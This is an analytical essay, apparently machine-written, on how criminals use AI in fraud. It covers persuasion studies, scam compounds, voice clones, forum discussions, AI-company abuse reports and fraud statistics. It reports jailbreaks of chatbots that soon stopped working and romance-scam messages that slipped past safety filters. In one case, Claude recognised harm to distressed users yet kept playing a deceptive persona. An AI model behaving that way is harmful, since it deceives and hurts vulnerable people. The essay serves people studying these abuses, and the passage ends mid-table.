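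Changing someone's opinion is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't reliably predict what the person will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing their opinions and the worst for getting them to sign. The strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced, so the researchers could have missed a weak link between opinion and action, though a strong one seems unlikely.

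Trust may not change what people do with money either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how much of a possible £97 lottery prize they would give to charity. Some discussed it first with an AI, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, yet average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance. The AI wasn't instructed to persuade anyone, and people knew it was an AI, so this doesn't show that a manipulative AI would fail. But it is a reason to be cautious about using the trust scores in the romance-baiting experiment to predict what people would do with their money.

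*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to investment fraud. It reports nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, health and finance. Each experiment included a decision about real money. An AI with a hidden goal could change both beliefs and behaviour, though the results varied by subject and country. But the researchers compared the AI with information cards rather than human persuaders, so the experiments can't show whether it would do better than a scammer.

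Such experiments may also understate the danger. Victims of romance-baiting often start with a small deposit, which is closer to the requests in these studies than sending their life savings would be. In the petition experiments, AI got the most additional signatures from people who already supported the cause, and scammers spend the first stage of a scam looking for receptive people. Experiments also measure the average effect, but a scam can make money from one person in a thousand, so an AI that has little effect on most people could still be very effective with the few who are most lonely or trusting.

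The effects of a single conversation fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy discussions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. But a scammer talks to the victim every day and can take the money before the trust fades.

No ethics board would let researchers take people's savings, but researchers could still run a fairer test than anyone has so far. They could compare AI with experienced salespeople working on commission, have both make the same request, and run the conversations for a month or more.

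### What automation would mean for trafficked workers

If AI took over all the chatting in the Myanmar division, about 260 of its 300 jobs would disappear. Traffickers supply many of these workers, so automation might reduce forced labour, a possibility Greenberg mentions. Gressel and colleagues expect police raids to push operations toward automation by making it harder to rely on large numbers of captive workers.

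Erin West, a former California prosecutor who runs the anti-scam organisation Operation Shamrock, fears this would make scammers harder to catch. Compounds are large and visible, and must house, feed and guard their workers. With AI, West told Greenberg, scammers could work from "somebody's two-bedroom apartment". Police would then have fewer buildings to raid and fewer escaped workers to explain how the operation was run.

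Compounds may also keep trafficking people after AI becomes the cheaper way to chat, because they can still hold captives for ransom. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers on the romance-baiting study, points out that compounds make money from the captives themselves as well as from their work. One insider's family paid $40,000 to get him out of Myanmar. When another insider asked to stop scamming, his team leader told him he first had to repay what the company had spent bringing him to Cambodia.

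Automation therefore seems more likely to reduce how many new people traffickers recruit than to free the people they already hold. Gressel and colleagues, who note that thousands remain trapped, want governments to treat these captives as victims, give them legal immunity for the crimes they were forced to commit, and help them rebuild their lives.

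## Do cloned voices and faked videos create new kinds of fraud?

Scammers mostly use cloned voices and faked videos to tell the same stories they told before AI. But the fakes can also fool people who check someone's identity by voice or face, which can make fraud more effective as well as cheaper.

A deepfake is AI-generated video or audio that imitates a real person, and a voice clone is a deepfake of someone's voice. Deepfakes are the hardest case for the view that AI merely makes fraud cheaper. Before LLMs, plenty of scammers could write a decent email, but hardly any could phone a stranger and sound like that stranger's daughter.

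### Three old scams and their AI versions

Scammers posing as a relative in trouble never depended on a good imitation, as Allen's fake cousin on a bad line shows. A cloned voice makes the caller more convincing when the target is deciding who is calling. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) mentions reports of calls in which a supposed family member describes an accident, an arrest or a kidnapping, and then the scammer takes over to demand money. The cloned voice may be needed for only a sentence or two. Cloning also takes some extra work, because the scammer needs a recording of the right relative.

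Fraudsters who pose as executives to order transfers have also succeeded without AI. Fox News reported on suspects accused of phoning companies in Europe, posing as senior executives and telling staff to send money. The report included an estimate that criminals had taken $1.8 billion from companies this way in two years. In April 2018 a man pleaded guilty in the United States to joining a conspiracy that got mid-level employees to wire out millions of dollars, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Israeli-Moroccan Man Sentenced to 43 Months in Prison*. Mid-level employees may never have spoken to the chief executive, so they may not know what the real voice sounds like. Cloned voices and faked videos matter more when the employee knows the executive's voice or asks for a video call before paying.

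In the celebrity scam, a fake video of a famous person recommending an investment replaces a photograph captioned with an invented quotation. This mainly changes the advert, which is the scammer's first contact with the victim. Viewers don't know the celebrity personally and can't ask questions, so they never had much of a way to check the endorsement. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) cites a New York Times finding that Meta ran over 150,000 political scam adverts in seven years, involving deepfakes and other misleading content. The total doesn't separate the deepfakes from the rest, so it can't show whether fake video deceives more people than a doctored photograph.

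### Can people hear or see the difference?

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 Americans. They played pairs of short recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether both came from the same person. Like someone answering the phone, the listeners didn't know that some of the voices were AI. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked 1,290 listeners the same question about the voices of 100 public figures, using a newer cloning system.

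| Pair of recordings | Heard as the same person, Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Heard as the same person, Tang and Groh (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

In both experiments, the clone convinced fewer listeners than a real recording did, but it came much closer than a stranger's voice did. Scores in the second experiment are probably lower because it compared excerpts from separate interviews, and people sound different from one day to the next. Listeners in that experiment rejected 31% of the genuine pairs.

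People also do badly when they know they are listening for AI. Another 300 listeners in the study by Barrington and colleagues heard one clip at a time and correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. Many other studies have found accuracy between 60% and 80%, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Hearing a scam script doesn't seem to help. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 16 scam-call openings to 22 people, who classified only 37.5% of them correctly. Most listeners took five of the eight human recordings for AI. The sample is tiny and the AI voices were generic, but the result suggests that suspicion alone makes people mistake human callers for AI.

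Training listeners hasn't solved the problem of detecting AI-generated voices. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes the gains from training as modest. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, a brief course changed listeners' brain responses but didn't make them more accurate at identifying fake speech.

A parent might do much better than these listeners, who mostly heard strangers. Even with Tang and Groh's public figures, 78% of judgements came from people who hadn't recognised the speaker. The evidence on familiar voices is thin and old. *Creation and Detection of German Voice Deepfakes* (2021) tested clones of a professor's voice. Seventeen of the professor's colleagues and other faculty members caught only 27% of the fakes, the same share as a larger group in which most people had never heard the professor speak.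 Students who knew the voice well did much better. So familiarity may help some listeners, but cloning has improved a lot since 2021.

Faked faces can be as hard to detect as cloned voices. Barrington and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people did no better than chance at judging whether a portrait photograph was real. Accuracy for video varies widely, from slightly above chance for clips of people talking to 80% or more for fabricated political speeches.

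These experiments measured recognition rather than financial losses. A frightened parent on a bad line would presumably be easier to fool than a paid listener, but might also call the child back. None of the experiments compared a cloned voice with an actor using the same script, which would be necessary to find out how much cloning adds to a scam.

### An automated caller without a familiar voice

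*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could run the whole call. In the trial, 240 volunteers each played the secretary of an invented company and took three phone calls. They didn't know that the callers were bots or that one of them was after a secret, such as a password or the chief executive's direct number. The researchers explained this to them afterwards.

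The bots got the secret from 124 people, or 52%. Of those told only to act professionally, 77% gave it away, compared with 33% of those told that phone scammers had already attacked the company. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

The secrets were fictitious and the volunteers' job was to help callers, so these rates are weak evidence of how many real secretaries would give in. There was also no human caller for comparison. The bots used stock voices and imitated nobody the volunteers knew, so the trial is evidence about automation and cost rather than voice cloning. Of the 116 people who kept the secret, 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting a colleague or an email to the company's general address. They might have responded the same way to a perfect clone, because this check doesn't depend on how the caller sounds.

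### Cases, and how sure anyone is about the AI

The 2024 theft from Arup, a British engineering firm, is the best-known deepfake fraud. An employee in Hong Kong was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). The employee was then invited to a video conference, where a deepfake of the finance chief confirmed the request, and transferred $25 million. The scammers' story was typical of executive fraud, but without the video, the employee's suspicion might well have stopped it.

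A larger theft followed in Italy in February 2026. The chairman of Fideuram, a private bank, got a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from the head of its parent company, Intesa Sanpaolo, and then a phone call that seemed to come from a senior lawyer. The bank sent €95 million abroad and has yet to recover about €36 million of it, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026). Two sources told Reuters that the callers had cloned the lawyer's voice. Il Post reports that the chairman knew the lawyer personally and thought the voice was the lawyer's.

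The fraud relied on much besides the cloned voice, though. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026), which draws on a court's seizure decree, reports that the first message came from an unfamiliar number, but its tone and references were enough to reassure the chairman. The fake lawyer sent a forged power of attorney and eleven payment instructions on the firm's letterhead. The head of finance had meanwhile received a separate fake message saying that the chairman would be in touch about urgent transfers. Williams regards that message, which needed no AI, as the decisive one.

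In November 2026, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three men over a similar scheme. The prosecutors allege that the group targeted thousands of companies and used AI to imitate chief executives on phone and video calls, before passing employees on to fake lawyers. One defendant mostly played British lawyers and had a handwritten script for the role, according to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). Heaton (2026) notes in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* that nobody has been convicted and that lawyers for one of the three deny the charges.

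| Case | Sum | Basis for saying the scammers used AI |
|---|---|---|
| British-based firm, 2019 | $220,000 | *Warning* (2023) describes a clone of the victim's manager |
| Arup, Hong Kong, 2024 | $25 million | News reports of a deepfake on a video call |
| Massimo Moratti, Italian businessman, 2025 | Nearly €1 million, later recovered | Reuters reports an AI imitation of a minister's voice as fact |
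| Fideuram, Italy, 2026 | €95 million, more than half recovered | Two unnamed sources |
| Companies in several countries, 2024–2026 | More than $129 million | Prosecutors' allegation |

The last row is the largest and the least settled. The prosecutors' press release doesn't explain how the imitation worked or which technology the group used, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026). The six losses the release itemises total only $31.9 million.

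Many family-emergency cases have even less evidence of voice cloning. A good actor, or simple panic, could also convince a victim that the caller sounded exactly like a grandson. Only a recording, seized equipment or a confession would settle whether the voice was cloned, and few families record their calls.

### Have these scams increased?

Official figures can't isolate the effect of voice cloning. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020, according to the FTC (2026). Effective cloning could produce such a rise, but more than half of the money went to people posing as businesses or government agencies. These scams can grow without cloning, because someone who gets a call from "the bank" has usually never heard the caller's voice before. The total also doesn't show how much went to scammers posing as relatives.

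The FBI has begun to record whether fraud victims mention AI, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) gives some of the results for 2025. Victims linked AI to just over $5 million of losses from calls from fake relatives in distress, more than $30 million from business email compromise (about 1% of that category's losses), and $632 million from investment fraud (7%). The investment fraud figure covers every use of AI, including chat, and not only fake celebrities.

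At face value, these figures mean that cloned relatives are a very small part of fraud, but the figures are probably too low. Victims can report a clone only if they notice it, and fewer people notice the better clones. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet. Fideuram lost its money in February 2026, its chairman resigned in March for "personal reasons", and the public learned about the theft in September. Some victims may also wrongly blame AI, because losing money to an AI is less embarrassing than losing it to a stranger with a vaguely similar voice. I don't expect these errors to cancel out, but nobody has measured either.

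### What would count as a new kind of harm?

Scammers use cloned voices and faked videos to tell old stories, and a new story would be the clearest sign of a new kind of fraud. The accident, the secret takeover and the celebrity's investment tip are all older than voice cloning.

It is more plausible that voice cloning has created a new class of victim. The conspiracy of 2018 targeted mid-level employees. The Fideuram scammers fooled a bank chairman with the voice of someone he knew, and Moratti sent money to someone posing as a minister. People like these used to be harder to deceive by phone because they often know the people a scammer would want to imitate. However, two cases, both from Italy, are too few to establish a trend.

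The strongest candidate for a new kind of fraud is one that exploits the loss of voices and faces as proof of identity. As *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out, a voice can sound convincingly like a person without having come from that person. Seeing a face is losing its value in the same way. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that managers at a telecommunications company kept collecting a departed employee's salary for almost five years. When the personnel department finally asked for an exit interview by video, they allegedly used AI to put the employee's face on an impostor. The alleged fraud had not needed AI until then. Live face-swapping now takes one public photograph and a consumer graphics card, according to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026).

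How much harm this does depends on how many people the check used to protect. If 100 people would pay a caller they believed, and knowing the real voice used to protect 80 of them, then a clone that reduces that to 40 raises the number who pay from 20 to 60, tripling the success rate. But if the check protected only ten, because most targets had never heard the real voice or blamed the bad line, losing it completely raises the number who pay from 90 to 100. The success of the old scams suggests that the check did little for many targets, but it mattered for Arup's employee, who had doubts and then saw a familiar face.

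By this test, AI makes fraud against some targets more effective, not merely cheaper, since no amount of cheap labour would have produced the right voice. Other checks can replace recognising a voice. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that an employee at a New York investment firm had already authorised $2.85 million for a fake deal when the operations department stopped the payment. Families rarely have a similar check on payments. Voice cloning also harms them in a way that no fraud figure includes, because a relative who really is in trouble may now have to prove it.

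## How much do criminals use AI, and for which tasks?

Scammers who talk to victims for a living use AI every day, mainly to translate and write messages. Criminals on open hacking forums had found much less use for it by the end of 2025. Both groups mostly use AI for tasks they already did, but in 2026 one operation had AI chat unsupervised with thousands of people.

### Forum users were mostly disappointed

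In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) studied what criminals write to one another about AI. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" in CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They kept the 97,895 matching threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

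Far fewer than 97,895 of these threads are about AI, because the search words included "model" and one matching post was enough to include a whole thread. When software sorted the threads by topic, no AI topic had more than 100 new threads in any month.

Two of the researchers read 3,203 threads closely. They took 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and an AI classifier picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to concern AI-assisted programming. The classifier was a poor guide, because other uses of AI were far more common in the random threads. Since four-fifths of the threads they read closely were chosen for seeming to concern programming, the study is stronger on hacking than on fraud. One researcher also went through more than 20,000 further discussions.

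Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two scenarios. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents do the work of a whole criminal gang, and one person can buy and run the package. In "vibercrime", AI helps people write code and brings in more beginners, but criminals still make money in the same ways. They found small signs of both, and concluded that even vibercrime may overstate what had happened by the end of 2025.

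Beginners gained little from AI because they could already copy ready-made programs. Experienced programmers saved some time, much as they did in their legal jobs. Chatbots that sellers advertise as free of safeguards, known as "dark AI", attracted a lot of excitement, but hardly anyone described doing anything useful with one. People who claimed to have built one admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot that anyone could have set up.

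AI did catch on in already automated schemes that earn very little per attempt. Forum users filled websites with AI-written articles to collect advertising money, and earned a few hundred dollars a week selling AI-written e-books. They also used AI in romance scams and in a related fraud, posing as women selling sexual images and chat. Some tried to talk to more victims at once, while others made more convincing pictures and voice messages for a few victims. Many of these methods still took a lot of manual work.

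A smaller study, covered in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, found more interest in using AI for fraud. It examined 163 threads from 21 forums between January and July 2025. Sellers offered AI systems that phone victims, and assistants that suggest what human callers should say during a call. Benoît Dupont, a criminologist and co-author, warned that advertising these products doesn't mean criminals have adopted them. He expects AI to benefit scams sooner than malware, partly because individuals have less protection than organisations, but called this forecast very uncertain.

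### Crowded markets and blocked chatbots

Hughes and colleagues think saturation and safeguards have kept AI from spreading further on the forums.

A scheme is saturated when so many people run it that each earns very little, as in the commons model of phishing. AI can worsen saturation, because someone who earns less from each website can use it to publish more of them, and so can competitors. Forum users who ran romance and sexual-chat frauds complained that victims had grown wary of automated messages, or now went to companion chatbots and OnlyFans instead. Some users favoured fewer, more personal conversations. One advised another to advertise that the woman in the pictures was real, and to charge more.

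These complaints come from people whose income had fallen, and they may have misjudged the reason. Their income also fell partly because Google had begun answering searches with its own AI summaries, so fewer people visited the websites. The forums are good evidence that AI hasn't made these schemes lucrative, but weaker evidence about why.

Hughes and colleagues argue that chatbot safeguards don't have to be perfect, because the trouble and expense of avoiding them are enough to stop people from building a lasting business on misused chatbots. After late 2024, forum users reported that ways around the major chatbots' restrictions were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Models that run on a criminal's own computer don't have this problem, but users found them slower and less capable. The argument may weaken as downloadable models improve.

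Safeguards probably do more to limit malware and abusive images than to limit the friendly conversations that the most costly scams depend on. When Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting dialogues through three widely available safety filters, the filters flagged none of them. Each message looks harmless, like a question about how somebody's day went.

### In the compounds, everyone used ChatGPT

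Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024. All 34 they interviewed from then into 2025 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. The researchers say the AI use they observed dates from mid-2024 onwards.

They call a use "routine" if at least 75% of the 34 described it, and "emerging" if fewer than 35% did:

| Use of AI in the compounds | How common |
|---|---|
| Translating messages, improving their tone and drafting replies from the chat so far | Routine |
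| Swapping faces on short video calls that "prove" the persona is real | Routine |
| Writing many versions of an opening message | Emerging |
| Sharing collections of instructions that had worked well | Emerging |
| Helping one worker answer several victims at the same time | Emerging |

Workers learned a standard procedure of copying text into ChatGPT and pasting the answer back. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. An AI specialist at one syndicate said in November 2024 that LLMs save time and make "our scripts more convincing". This suggests that AI makes fraud both cheaper and more effective, but nobody outside the syndicate has checked whether the scripts are more convincing.

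The 34 people are a small, non-random sample, but their unanimous answer is strong evidence that AI was common in the compounds they knew. It doesn't show how much of the work AI did, because a worker who uses AI to polish a few sentences and one who has it draft every reply both count as daily users. Insiders had heard of operations automating the first contact with targets, but none reported an AI that handled all of the trust-building.

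### Why both accounts can be right

Hughes and colleagues studied the forums, which are open to anyone and where many people work alone for small sums. They deliberately left out serious organised crime and acknowledge that they couldn't see into closed groups. Gressel and colleagues, by contrast, studied the compounds, which are organised crime operations with money, training departments and AI specialists on the payroll.

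An AI that writes text is also more useful to a scam compound, where most of the staff write all day, often to people whose language they don't speak. A hacker who reuses a ready-made program gains little from it.

The researchers also asked different questions. Gressel and colleagues asked whether insiders used AI, while Hughes and colleagues asked whether it had disrupted the way criminals work. If everyone in a scam compound uses ChatGPT but the managers, scripts and captive workers are the same, the compound has adopted AI without much change to how it works.

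One of the forum study's arguments doesn't apply to the compounds. Hughes and colleagues found hardly any AI tools or guides for sale on the forums, and reason that there would be more if AI gave criminals a real advantage. But a compound with its own specialists doesn't need to buy tools from strangers and has little reason to share what it has learned. Other sellers may also be elsewhere, as the researchers point out. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), for example, mentions a 2025 case in which someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers.

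The University of Edinburgh's summary of the forum study is titled *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, which is fair for hacking but too broad for fraud. Even on the forums, according to the summary, AI worked best for disguising automated activity and running social media bots, some of which make money from fraud.

### What AI companies find in scammers' accounts

AI companies can read what scammers type into their models, so they have the most direct evidence of which tasks scammers use AI for. OpenAI has published a series of cases since February 2025.

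OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT mainly for translation. Its members mostly worked in Chinese but chatted with targets in Japanese and English. Less often, they gave ChatGPT a persona's biography and asked for a reply in the voice of, for example, a flirtatious young woman. They also had it write comments under strangers' social media posts, often about golf, to attract men over 40. Many attempts failed. Some targets recognised the scam and said so, and some comments got no response.

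Later operations used AI for more of the work. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a Cambodian group that invited people to WhatsApp groups where about six "investors" were discussing their trades. The scammers had written every part and used ChatGPT to translate the whole conversation from Chinese in one go. A Nigerian group asked ChatGPT how to reach wealthy people in Latin America with social media adverts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers fake law firms that offered to recover money that people had lost to scammers. The fake firms most often used ChatGPT to translate messages, but they also used it to forge lawyers' membership cards.

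The scammers also used ChatGPT to run their offices. One centre, probably in Myanmar, used it to assign desks and dormitory places. In a Cambodian operation that posed as a dating agency for Indonesian men, Chinese-speaking supervisors used it to communicate with their Indonesian-speaking staff. The operation also used it to write daily reports listing how much the scammers hoped to take from each victim in a final payment they called the "kill".

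The most recent of these cases shows a similar mix of uses. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. Its members used ChatGPT for dating profiles, translation, forged passports and pictures of fake trading screens. They also made job adverts promising free flights and meals, and kept records of workers' debts and fines.

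OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI mainly "as a scaling and efficiency tool", fitting it into existing scams. This is good evidence that the scammers were trying to make fraud cheaper rather than more effective. It is little evidence of the results, because OpenAI can't see whether a better-written message persuaded anyone who would otherwise have refused. OpenAI also thinks a scam's success depends in large part on how it reaches people, such as through targeted adverts, whether or not it uses AI.

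These reports cover only scammers who used the company's own models and got caught, so they would miss a group running a downloaded model on its own machines. Estimates of scale are also uncertain because they come largely from what the scammers wrote. The dating agency's messages suggested it was talking to hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't confirm either figure.

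OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. This estimate has the same limitation, because the company can count only the scam use it recognises. A scammer may also send one message written with ChatGPT to thousands of people, while someone who checks a message usually protects only themselves.

### An operation in which AI did the talking

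Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported the case closest to full automation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps for American users and advertised them as fully human, though about three-quarters of the profiles were AI personas. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude generated about 2.36 million messages.

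The studio paid real people to do what Claude couldn't, such as appear on live video calls and follow users on social media. Even these workers wrote little themselves, because another AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. The studio's software also tracked users who had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Claude's safeguards barely hindered the studio, because the studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, users revealed that they were seriously ill or in acute distress. Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character.

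These apps make money differently from romance-baiting. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches and paid for more, so the studio earned money during the conversation and didn't need a skilled person to step in and talk anyone into a large investment. The case therefore shows that AI can keep deceptive chats going on a huge scale, but not that it can persuade people to hand over their savings.

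Human workers could have written as many messages as Claude, which averaged about 169,000 a day. A person who sent one every 30 seconds for 12 hours would send 1,440, so about 117 people could have kept up. The Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues described had more than twice that many chat workers. AI let an app studio work on this scale without recruiting and managing so many people.

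### Half of spam is AI-written

Researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to estimate how much unsolicited and malicious email AI writes, which interviews and case reports can't show. They analyzed messages from February 2022 to April 2025 and found that by the end of that period AI was writing at least 51% of spam and at least 14% of business email compromise attacks.

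Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) uses emails sent before ChatGPT's release to estimate how often its AI-writing detector raises false alarms. It assumes that people wrote nearly all of those emails, so it counts any that the detector flagged as false alarms. If, to use invented numbers, the detector flagged 2% of the early emails and 52% of the recent ones, false alarms would account for at most about 1 point of the 52%. AI would then have written at least 51% of the recent emails, and more if the detector missed some. The method also assumes that human spammers still write as they did in 2022. If they have picked up phrases from AI, the estimate is too high.

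Hao, the lead author, told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly used AI to remove typing and grammar mistakes from their emails rather than to change their strategies. They also used it to produce several versions of the same message.

The 51% is a share of spam, so it doesn't show that people receive more of it. The total would be the same if spammers had used AI to write half of the emails they would otherwise have written by hand. The lower figure for business email compromise fits the idea that AI helps most where criminals send a lot of text. An email asking one employee to change a payment may be only a few lines long, and the hard part is choosing the right employee and moment.

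### Which tasks do more than save labour?

Scammers already had a way to do almost everything for which they now use AI.

| Task | Earlier method | What AI adds |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies | Scripts that workers copied and pasted | Quicker replies that fit what the target wrote |
| Making profiles, adverts and forged documents | Stolen photos, templates and image editors | Less time and skill |
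| Running the office | Managers and clerks | Less clerical work |
| Translating chats | Translation software or bilingual workers | Fluent messages in languages that nobody on the staff speaks |
| Varying mass emails | Templates with interchangeable phrases | Versions that have less in common |
| Appearing on video calls | A person who briefly posed as the persona | The persona's face on any worker |
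| Holding whole conversations | Large teams of chat workers | The same volume with far fewer people |

Using AI for drafting, design and office work mostly cuts scammers' costs. This matters to their profits, but having AI draw up a dormitory list, for example, doesn't make victims worse off. AI replies that fit the conversation better than a script might also persuade more people, though none of these sources measured that.

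AI translation saves a large scam compound the expense of recruiting Japanese speakers, but it can also let a small group of Chinese speakers defraud people they couldn't communicate with before.

Varying the wording of a scam email can raise its success rate without making it more persuasive. Hughes and colleagues note that defenders catch mass-produced messages by looking for shared patterns. If each copy is different, more copies may reach an inbox, so more of the people a scammer writes to could be fooled.

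Face-swapping is the clearest case of AI letting a scam operation do something it could not do before. The Cambodian group in OpenAI's first report used photographs of a real American fashion influencer. A convincing face swap lets a worker take video calls as that influencer. Without one, the scammers would have had to keep making excuses to avoid them, because no stand-in could have matched the face.

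## Do fraud statistics show an effect of AI?

Fraud statistics don't clearly show an effect of AI. Reported US fraud losses have grown by more than three-quarters since ChatGPT's release, but they grew faster in the years before it, and no official figure separates AI's contribution from other causes. Some recent figures are weak evidence that there are more victims who each lose less, which is what cheaper fraud would produce.

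### What the FBI counts as AI-related

The FBI first labelled complaints as "AI related" in 2025. It gave the label to 22,364 of the 1,008,597 complaints it received that year, or 2.2%. These complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.877 billion in reported losses, or 4.3%.

A complaint is labeled AI-related if it refers to AI. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the type of crime, but the definition doesn't require evidence that the scammers used AI. The label therefore depends mostly on what victims noticed and chose to mention.

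Victims can easily miss a scammer's use of AI. Someone who chatted with a scammer for two months can't know whether ChatGPT translated the messages. Awareness of AI may also matter. Complaints from people aged 60 or over got the AI label 1.6% of the time, compared with 2.7% for people aged 17 or under. But teenagers also report different crimes, mainly extortion, so awareness may not fully explain the difference.

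The label can also include cases in which the scammers used no AI. A victim may wrongly suspect a voice clone, or may have lost money to a fake "AI trading program" that used AI only as a sales pitch. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, mentions lawsuits against companies that exaggerated how much customers could earn with their AI products. Nobody has counted how many of the 22,364 complaints involve scammers who used no AI.

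The $893 million is probably too low, though it isn't strictly the "floor" that SecureWorld calls it, because some of the money may have nothing to do with scammers' use of AI. The FBI also concludes that the figure is too low, but its argument is weak. Victims linked AI to $632 million of more than $8 billion in investment fraud, and the FBI takes the difference as proof that many victims don't realise how far AI is involved. The difference would be just as large if the other scammers had not used AI.

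Better evidence comes from the scammers. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders from scam compounds about AI, and all of them used ChatGPT in their daily work. Such compounds are behind a lot of investment fraud, yet only 6% of the Americans who reported investment fraud to the FBI mentioned AI. Unless the insiders' compounds were very unusual, most victims of AI-assisted investment fraud didn't know that the scammers had used AI.

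### Gallup asked every victim

A survey can ask every victim whether a scam involved AI, instead of waiting for some of them to mention it. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. It asked whether anyone in their household had been "deceived by a scammer" into losing money, or into giving access to a financial account, during 2025. The 472 people who described such a scam then went through a list of possible features, and 12% said the scam had included AI or a deepfake.

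With so few cases, the true share could be from about 7% to 17%. Respondents also had to judge for themselves whether AI was involved, which Gallup warns may be difficult to detect. The 12% therefore measures what victims believe, as does the FBI's 2.2%.

The two figures differ partly because people remember more when asked, and partly because the figures cover different events. Gallup counted only scams in which a household lost money, while the FBI's total includes threats, stalking, data breaches and unsuccessful phishing emails. Half of the victims in Gallup's survey lost $500 or less, and 40% of the scams involved a website that collected financial or personal information.

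It would be a mistake to apply the 12% to Gallup's estimate of total losses, because it is a share of scams and not of money. Gallup puts the total for 2025 at $68 billion, by multiplying three numbers:

5.8% of adults × 267 million adults × $4,371 average loss ≈ $68 billion

A few very large losses dominate the average, so the total could be anywhere from $33 billion to $114 billion.

The survey also found that victims reported only 13% of the scams to the FTC or federal law enforcement. They reported 3% of scams that cost under $125 and 20% of those that cost $2,000 or more. Official data therefore overstate the average loss and include few of the small scams that AI might be multiplying.

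The Consumer Federation of America tries to correct for under-reporting. It estimates that online crime cost Americans $148.2 billion in 2025, including $6.3 billion from AI-enabled fraud. Both figures are about seven times the FBI's, which leaves AI's share at about 4%. The $6.3 billion therefore allows for victims who never complained, but not for those who complained without knowing that AI was involved.

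### Why AI-related complaints have larger losses

The average loss reported in AI-related complaints to the FBI is about $39,900, nearly twice the average of about $20,700 for all complaints. This looks like a sign that AI makes fraud more effective.

Much of the gap comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, and its victims typically lose a lot of money whether or not AI is involved.

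| | AI-related complaints | All complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Share that concern investment fraud | 19% | 7% |
| Average loss, investment fraud | $145,100 | $118,500 |
| Average loss, everything else | $14,500 | $13,100 |
| Average loss overall | $39,900 | $20,700 |

If AI made no difference to the average loss from each kind of crime, AI-related complaints would average $118,500 for investment fraud and $13,100 for other crimes. Since 19% of them concern investment fraud, their overall average would be about $33,600. The mix of crimes alone therefore accounts for $12,900 of the $19,200 gap, or two-thirds.

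Sorting crimes into two groups is crude, and the FBI's tables have 26 types. The tables also give no type for 40% of the AI-related complaints. The same calculation with all 26 types, and with the unclassified complaints counted as another type, attributes about half of the gap to the mix of crimes.

The rest of the gap doesn't follow a clear pattern:

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all |
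|---|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise | 135 | $224,100 | $123,000 |
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $145,100 | $118,500 |
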